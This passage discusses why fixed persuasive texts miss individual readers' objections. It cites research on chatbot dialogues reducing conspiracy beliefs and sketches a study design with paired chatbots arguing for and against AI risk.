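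A fixed text may also miss the objection that is holding someone back. Inferential distance makes this worse because readers start from different places. One of Alexander's readers stopped when an essay tried to talk her out of a view she didn't hold. A conversation can adapt to each person's objections. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes research in which a personalised, evidence-based dialogue with a chatbot substantially and durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. A study could use the same method to answer each expert's doubts about AI risk, but it would also need an equally skilled chatbot to argue that the danger is exaggerated. If both chatbots moved experts equally far in opposite directions, the study would have measured their skill at persuasion rather than the strength of the argument.
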